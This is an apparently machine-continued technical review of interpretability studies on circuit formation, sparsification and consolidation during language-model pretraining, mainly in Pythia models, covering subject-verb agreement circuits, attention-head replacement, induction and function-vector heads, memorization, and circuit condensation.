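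Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, predict a simpler pattern, in which the network is redundant while it memorizes and shifts abruptly to synergy when it generalizes. They present this as an untested conjecture and cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support. That study found an early shift towards synergy, but the opposite shift as accuracy rose. It also grouped similar neurons into clusters, which may have concealed redundancy within each cluster.

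Clauw and colleagues also trained the most synergistic group of neurons alone, with the others set to zero. With strong weight decay, this subnetwork generalized in fewer epochs than the full network. But the remaining neurons did almost as well when trained alone. Retraining a subnetwork also doesn't show that the original network depended on it. Removing the group from each checkpoint would test this dependence directly.

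If Riedl and Rosas's conjecture is right, removing a single component should do little damage while a network is memorizing and much more after it generalizes, because redundant information survives the loss of one component and synergistic information may not. The image networks from 2018 fit only the second prediction. Those that generalized were vulnerable to targeted removal, as expected, but those that memorized were fragile under random removal, which redundancy should have prevented. None of these networks grokked, so they don't settle the question.

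Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) provide some related evidence from language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They recorded how strongly each attention head contributed while a model wrote 100 tokens, then used these records to rank the heads from most redundant to most synergistic. Heads in the middle layers tended to be the most synergistic. Ablating the most synergistic heads first changed the model's output more than ablating heads in random order.

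In Pythia 1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. But each ranking compares heads only within one checkpoint, so it can't show whether the model as a whole became more synergistic. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also ablated only fully trained models. The network may come to depend on fewer neurons at the same time. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that the set of neurons accounting for half the measured effect broadly shrinks over Pythia's training. Removing heads one at a time and in pairs at each checkpoint would show whether the remaining parts compensate for each other or depend on each other.

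## Whether language models consolidate their circuits late in pretraining

A network can come to depend on fewer neurons without consolidating its circuits. Suppose a language model chooses between "is" and "are" with three separate groups of ten neurons, one for each of three sentence structures. Further training could trim each group to four neurons but keep the groups separate. It could also shift the work to 30 other neurons. Or it could consolidate the circuits by merging the three groups into one group of ten that handles all three structures.

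Only the merged model has consolidated its circuits. Counting neurons hardly distinguishes the two models, since the trimmed one uses 12 and the merged one uses 10. Ablation does distinguish them, because removing a group of neurons affects one sentence structure in the trimmed model and all three in the merged one. Researchers also have to run this test early in training to check whether the model shared one group across all three structures from the start.

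### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It studies one training run of Pythia 1B and ten of Pythia 410M, using public checkpoints that span all 143,000 steps of pretraining.

The models had to continue sentences like "The guard near the doctors" with a verb that agrees with "guard". Each sentence was paired with one that differed only in the number of its subject, such as "The guards near the doctors". A model got the pair right only if it preferred the singular verb after the first and the plural verb after the second. Up to step 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right, because they all preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, Pythia 1B scored 99.0% and the ten smaller runs had a median of 96.9%. The models learned agreement in the first 1.4% of training,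 and most of the circuit's changes came later.

At each checkpoint, the researchers measured an agreement gap, G:

G = average of ln(probability of the right verb ÷ probability of the wrong verb)

They calculated a component's necessity as the share of G that mean ablation removes, but they measured sufficiency with a swap:

sufficiency = (G − G after a swap) ÷ (G − G for the partner sentence)

The swap runs the model on "The guard near the doctors" but replaces the component's output with its output on "The guards near the doctors". G for the partner sentence is still calculated with the first sentence's verb as the correct one, so it is negative. Sufficiency is 100% if the swap shifts the choice of verb as much as changing the subject would. This test is weaker than ablating everything outside a circuit, because it shows that a component can carry the information about grammatical number,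 but not that it could do the task without the rest of the model.

In the final Pythia 1B checkpoint, G is 3.48, which makes the right verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Mean-ablating L13.H7 (head 7 of layer 13) lowers G to 1.15, so its necessity is (3.48 − 1.15) ÷ 3.48, or 67%. Swapping its output changes G to −1.25, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 1.25) ÷ (2 × 3.48), or 68%.

### Fewer neurons, mostly by step 18,000

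The researchers estimated how much each MLP neuron at the position of the subject ("guard") contributed to the agreement gap. They then ranked the neurons and counted how many of the top ones it took to reach 50% on both scores. They made a new ranking at every checkpoint. The table gives this count for Pythia 1B, along with the scores of three attention heads. Each head's score is the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency.

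| Step | Subject neurons needed | L15.H7 | L15.H2 | L13.H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The number of neurons fell from 555 to 21 in the first 13% of training, then rose to 41 and ended at 31. The researchers tested only group sizes that were powers of two and estimated the values in between, so the difference between 21 and 31 may mean little.

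Pythia 410M followed a similar course. In the eight runs without training problems, the median circuit size fell from 473 neurons at step 2,000 to 20 at step 18,000 and 14 at the end. After step 18,000, the circuit shrank in five runs, grew in two and stayed the same size in one. The circuits clearly shrank after the models had learned agreement, but they showed only a weak tendency to keep shrinking late in pretraining.

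Training mostly trimmed the existing circuit. In Pythia 1B, it shrank from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were among the earlier 42, and 18 of them were still in the final set. Ranking the neurons poorly at early checkpoints could exaggerate the shrinkage, but a second scoring method gave much the same result. With either method, the top 16 neurons supplied a far larger share of the neurons' total effect at the end of training than at step 2,000.

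However, the count uses a threshold of 50%, so up to half of the effect may come from many other neurons. When the researchers raised the threshold to 70%, the count for Pythia 1B rose again at the final checkpoint. The count also covers only the subject's position. The researchers think the late rise occurred because the final model relies more on neurons at the position where it predicts the verb. Part of the circuit may have moved to other positions while the part at the subject shrank.

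The training loss spiked in the other two runs of Pythia 410M, and the number of neurons rose sharply at the same time. One of these runs needed 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, and the two sets shared none. Yet its accuracy on agreement showed no comparable drop. A model can evidently replace all of its leading neurons with little change in its behaviour.

### A different head takes over

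Attention heads carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. In Pythia 1B, L15.H7 and L15.H2 accounted for most of this transfer at step 2,000. By step 18,000, L13.H7 contributed more than either, and its contribution kept growing until the end of training, although L15.H2 still made a smaller contribution.

The neurons stayed the same while the heads changed. To find out which head a neuron acted through, the researchers swapped the neuron's activity and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the swap while holding the neuron's input to one head fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the leading neurons acted mainly through L15.H7, and by the end they acted mainly through L13.H7. The replacement account therefore fits the heads in this circuit, and the building-on account fits the neurons.

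The new head also draws on more of the sentence, so in this respect the late circuit is more complex than the early one. At step 2,000, L15.H7 read the number almost entirely from the subject. By the end, L13.H7 read it partly from the subject and partly from the preposition, where the model had stored a copy of it.

In Pythia 410M, no run had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end, and six of the ten runs had a new leading head. Pythia 1B came to rely more on one head, but the leading head's score fell in eight of the ten 410M runs, in one case from 85.0% to 48.6%. Most runs came to depend on fewer subject neurons but less on any single head.

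Pythia 1B's accuracy fell slightly, from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end of pretraining. The researchers compare the shrinking circuit to grokking, but in grokking, accuracy on new inputs rises. The model's errors came in sentences where the nearer noun differed in number from the subject, and a heuristic that matches the verb to the nearest noun would produce the same errors. On this evidence, the sparser circuit was no more general than the diffuse one.

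### Tracking only the final circuit backwards

A researcher who started from the final Pythia 1B would identify L13.H7 as the leading head, look for it in earlier checkpoints, and largely overlook L15.H7. Because L13.H7 had almost no effect at step 2,000, the agreement circuit would seem not to have formed yet, even though the model was already right 99% of the time.

This method makes every circuit appear to grow steadily towards its final form, because it leaves out any components the model used earlier and then dropped. It also can't detect shrinking, since the list of components is fixed in advance. Nikankin and colleagues counted how many arithmetic neurons already matched their final heuristic, and this count has the same weakness. They partly addressed it by also measuring the heuristics that Pythia later lost.

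In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads, which copy repeated sequences, in three language models of about a billion parameters. When Xu screened every head afresh at each checkpoint, the early and final sets of induction heads overlapped by only about a third. Looking only at the final heads would misleadingly suggest that the circuit formed early and then changed little, because about two-thirds of them already behaved like induction heads within the first 0.3% to 2% of training.

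Both figures can be true at once. Suppose the final circuit has 12 heads, and eight of them, or two-thirds, were already in the early circuit. If the early circuit had 20 heads, then 12 of those later dropped out, and the two circuits share only eight of the 24 heads that appear in either. Looking backwards from the final circuit would reveal the eight shared heads but miss the 12 that dropped out.

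Xu then ablated the heads that had stopped behaving like induction heads. Some had become attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text, and ablating these no longer damaged induction. Others had become heads that detect repeated tokens, and ablating them still damaged induction, because induction involves finding a token's earlier occurrence. A head can therefore fail a test for one kind of behaviour and still be part of the circuit, so researchers need to ablate it to establish that the model has stopped using it.

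### Different heads, same algorithm

The computation may stay the same even when the heads that carry it out change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied this in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). One of their tasks used the sentence in which John hands a drink to Mary.

In the final models, Tigges and colleagues found a three-step algorithm. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Other heads use this to steer attention away from "John". The last group copies "Mary" to the output or lowers the score of "John". For each step, they ablated the relevant heads and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head that could have played the same part. They identified the heads again at each checkpoint, which avoids part of the problem with tracking backwards.

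Individual heads gained and lost behaviours during training. In Pythia 160M, L4.H6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through. Another head, which helped continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost this behaviour towards the end, just as a head in the last layer gained it. Yet the scores for the three steps changed little once the circuit had formed, and were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step.

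This is good evidence that training replaced components without replacing the main algorithm. But Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the final model and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. With a score of 50%, there could also have been a second mechanism that was active early and later disappeared, or one that changed throughout training.

They also measured circuit size for four tasks, including subject-verb agreement, and found no clear trend during training. This is consistent with the fall in the number of agreement neurons, because they counted only attention heads and whole MLP blocks, not the neurons inside the blocks.

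In other cases, a head changes function. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* describes this for function-vector heads, which represent the task shared by a prompt's examples. The researchers scored each head by inserting its average output from correct prompts into prompts for the same task with shuffled answers, then measuring how much more likely the right answer became.

Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction. So some induction heads, but not all, turn into heads that represent whole tasks. By the end of training, the two groups were largely separate. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. The researchers speculate that induction helps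 a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

This study ablated heads only in fully trained models. Removing function-vector heads severely damaged the models' ability to learn from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads, as long as the researchers kept the leading function-vector heads. Ablating both kinds of head at earlier checkpoints would show whether the ability shifted from one kind to the other during training, as the scores suggest.

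### From two heads to one

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) reports a clearer case of concentration late in training. Rivière and Trott examined how models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and repeated their ablations at every checkpoint they studied. For each pair of sentences, they compared the model's two representations of the word with people's ratings of how closely the two meanings were related. The representations explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for Pythia 14M, a very small model with 24 attention heads, and 52% for Pythia 410M.

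In Pythia 14M, two heads in layer 3 began attending from "lamb" to the word before it around the time the model learned to tell the meanings apart. Rivière and Trott ablated these heads separately and together at 154 checkpoints, using two other heads in the same layer as controls. They zeroed only the weights that determine where a head attends, so the head still passed on information but no longer selected which information to pass on.

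Ablating L3.H1 did more damage early in training, and ablating L3.H2 did more damage later. At step 2,000, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either one. By the end of training, ablating L3.H2 alone did nearly as much damage as ablating both. Rivière and Trott describe heads like these as "passing the baton".

L3.H2 now performed almost all of the function that two heads had shared before, but it was the less flexible of the two. In another test, Rivière and Trott put extra words between the informative word and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". L3.H1 still attended to "friendly", while L3.H2 attended mainly to "of". L3.H2 seems largely to follow a positional heuristic of attending to the word just before the noun, which works on the original sentences because the informative word is always there. It was not purely positional, since it attended somewhat more to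 informative words than to preceding words in general. But the concentration on one head did not produce a more general mechanism.

Pythia 410M had heads with much broader behaviour, some of which attended to the informative word wherever it appeared and whether it was a noun or a verb. But ablating six of these heads had a tiny effect on average and no detectable effect in the final layer by the end of training. A head that attends to the right word in many kinds of sentence may therefore not be necessary for the task. Other heads may have served as backups, or the model may not have depended on these heads for this task.

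### Memorized text also depends on few parts

Small size alone is not good evidence that a circuit is general. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, show that a tiny part of a model can also be essential for reciting memorized text. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

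To find the weights responsible in Pythia 1B, they did the following:

1. They took 64 memorized passages and simulated a training update on each one at a series of checkpoints.
2. They estimated how much each weight's change reduced the loss on the same passage.
3. They added up these estimates from the start of training to a chosen step.
4. They set the highest-scoring weights in the final model to zero, leaving out the embeddings.

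With estimates up to step 2,000, zeroing one weight in 5,000 left the model able to recite almost none of the passages. With estimates that ran later into training, zeroing one in 50,000 was enough. The smaller ablations only modestly affected the loss on other text.

Eichin and colleagues always ablated the final model, and the checkpoint determined only how much information they used to choose which weights to ablate. The tenfold drop in the share of weights may therefore just reflect a better choice, rather than memorization becoming more concentrated as training went on. To measure concentration over time, they would have to ablate each checkpoint. The result does show that, by the end of training, verbatim recall of these passages depended on a very small share of the weights, so a behaviour can be highly concentrated without being general.

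In models with up to a billion parameters, a single attention head could be almost as important. After the first head in the first layer was zeroed, the model could still recite only six of the 64 passages, although its loss on other text also rose by about 0.25. Because the passages were unrelated, the head probably does something that recall needs, such as passing on information about earlier tokens, rather than storing the passages itself. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

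General ability developed alongside memorization in these models rather than replacing it. By step 10,000, Pythia 1B correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages, and its score on a test of basic grammar was reaching its first plateau. For passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, updates from other text and from weight decay tended to weaken the model's recall, so the model needed repeated exposure to maintain it. These updates had little such effect on rarer memorized passages, which may explain how the model retained them with so few repetitions.

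### Training a model to concentrate a behaviour

Ordinary pretraining doesn't directly reward small circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (August 2026) shows what can happen when training does reward them. After each round of cutting and repair, the method keeps the smaller circuit only if task accuracy and general language performance stay within set limits. Otherwise, it restores the previous circuit and tries a smaller cut.

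The researchers applied this to four behaviours in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the one their main comparison method found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without training produced a larger circuit in 29 of 32 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights. When the researchers trained a model without removing connections, it still depended on its connections in about as spread-out a way as before.

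This makes it doubtful that further training alone concentrates circuits. Something about Pythia's ordinary training, possibly weight decay, did reduce the number of subject neurons, but the researchers who found the reduction don't explain it.

Some condensed circuits shrank by losing backup components. On the sentence about Mary and John, the condensed circuit in GPT-2 small kept all three main heads that copy the name and dropped three of the eight known backup heads. A circuit can evidently shrink this way while its main mechanism stays the same.

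The researchers also checked whether condensing one behaviour shrank the circuits for the other three. The target circuit shrank by a median factor of between 2 and 16, depending on the behaviour, while the median factor for every other behaviour stayed at 1.0. The method seems to have trimmed each behaviour's circuit separately, since we might expect merging shared mechanisms to change the other circuits too. Strong pressure towards small circuits can therefore produce concentration with no sign of consolidation across tasks.

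### Which studies test for consolidation

The syntactic circuit study tests whether one mechanism serves many inputs, but only at the final checkpoint. The researchers used sentences with a prepositional phrase to assemble, partly by hand, a circuit of 18 neurons and the attention head L13.H7. They then measured how necessary and sufficient the circuit was for other kinds of sentences.

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
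|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Clause with the subject acting | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Clause with the subject acted on | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Subject alone | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The walls of the nave | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked for new nouns and verbs. It failed most clearly when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", where sufficiency fell to 42%. The neurons that act on the verb may therefore work mainly when the previous word is a noun.

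By the end of training, then, a small mechanism served many sentence structures, as consolidation would predict. But the same result would appear if the model had used a shared mechanism from the start and merely trimmed it. The 555 neurons at step 2,000 might already have served all five kinds of sentence. The other studies leave similar gaps:

| Study | Inputs or behaviours it compares | What it measures | When |
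|---|---|---|---|
| *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* | Several sentence structures | Ablation and swaps | Final checkpoint |
| Rivière and Trott | Sentences with extra words or other parts of speech | Attention only | Throughout training |
| *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* | 19 tasks | Ablation | Final checkpoint |
| Tigges and colleagues | Four tasks, each with its own circuit | Ablation and circuit size | Throughout training |
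| *Circuit Condensation* | Four behaviours | Circuit size | Before and after added training |

The in-context learning study comes close to showing consolidation across a wider range of behaviour. The researchers chose the function-vector heads using 26 tasks, and ablating those heads reduced average performance on 19 other tasks. This suggests that the final models share these heads across tasks. Earlier in training, each task might have had its own heads, or the heads might have been shared as soon as they appeared. Scoring each task separately at each checkpoint would show which happened.

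None of these studies uses ablation to show that a mechanism came to handle more kinds of input as pretraining continued. Researchers could test this for subject-verb agreement with existing models and sentences. They could find a separate circuit for each sentence structure at steps 2,000, 18,000 and 143,000, then ablate each circuit and test the model on all the structures. If the circuits consolidate, ablating one should mostly impair performance on a single structure early in training and on all of them later.

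The experiment would also need a control for components that almost everything depends on. In Pythia 1B, mean-ablating the first layer's MLP at the subject raised the loss on the correct verb by 0.82, while ablating the MLP in layer 5 had almost no effect. The researchers left the first MLP out of their circuit for this reason. Removing such a component would hurt performance on every sentence structure even if the model had never merged any heuristics, so the experiment should include tasks unrelated to agreement.
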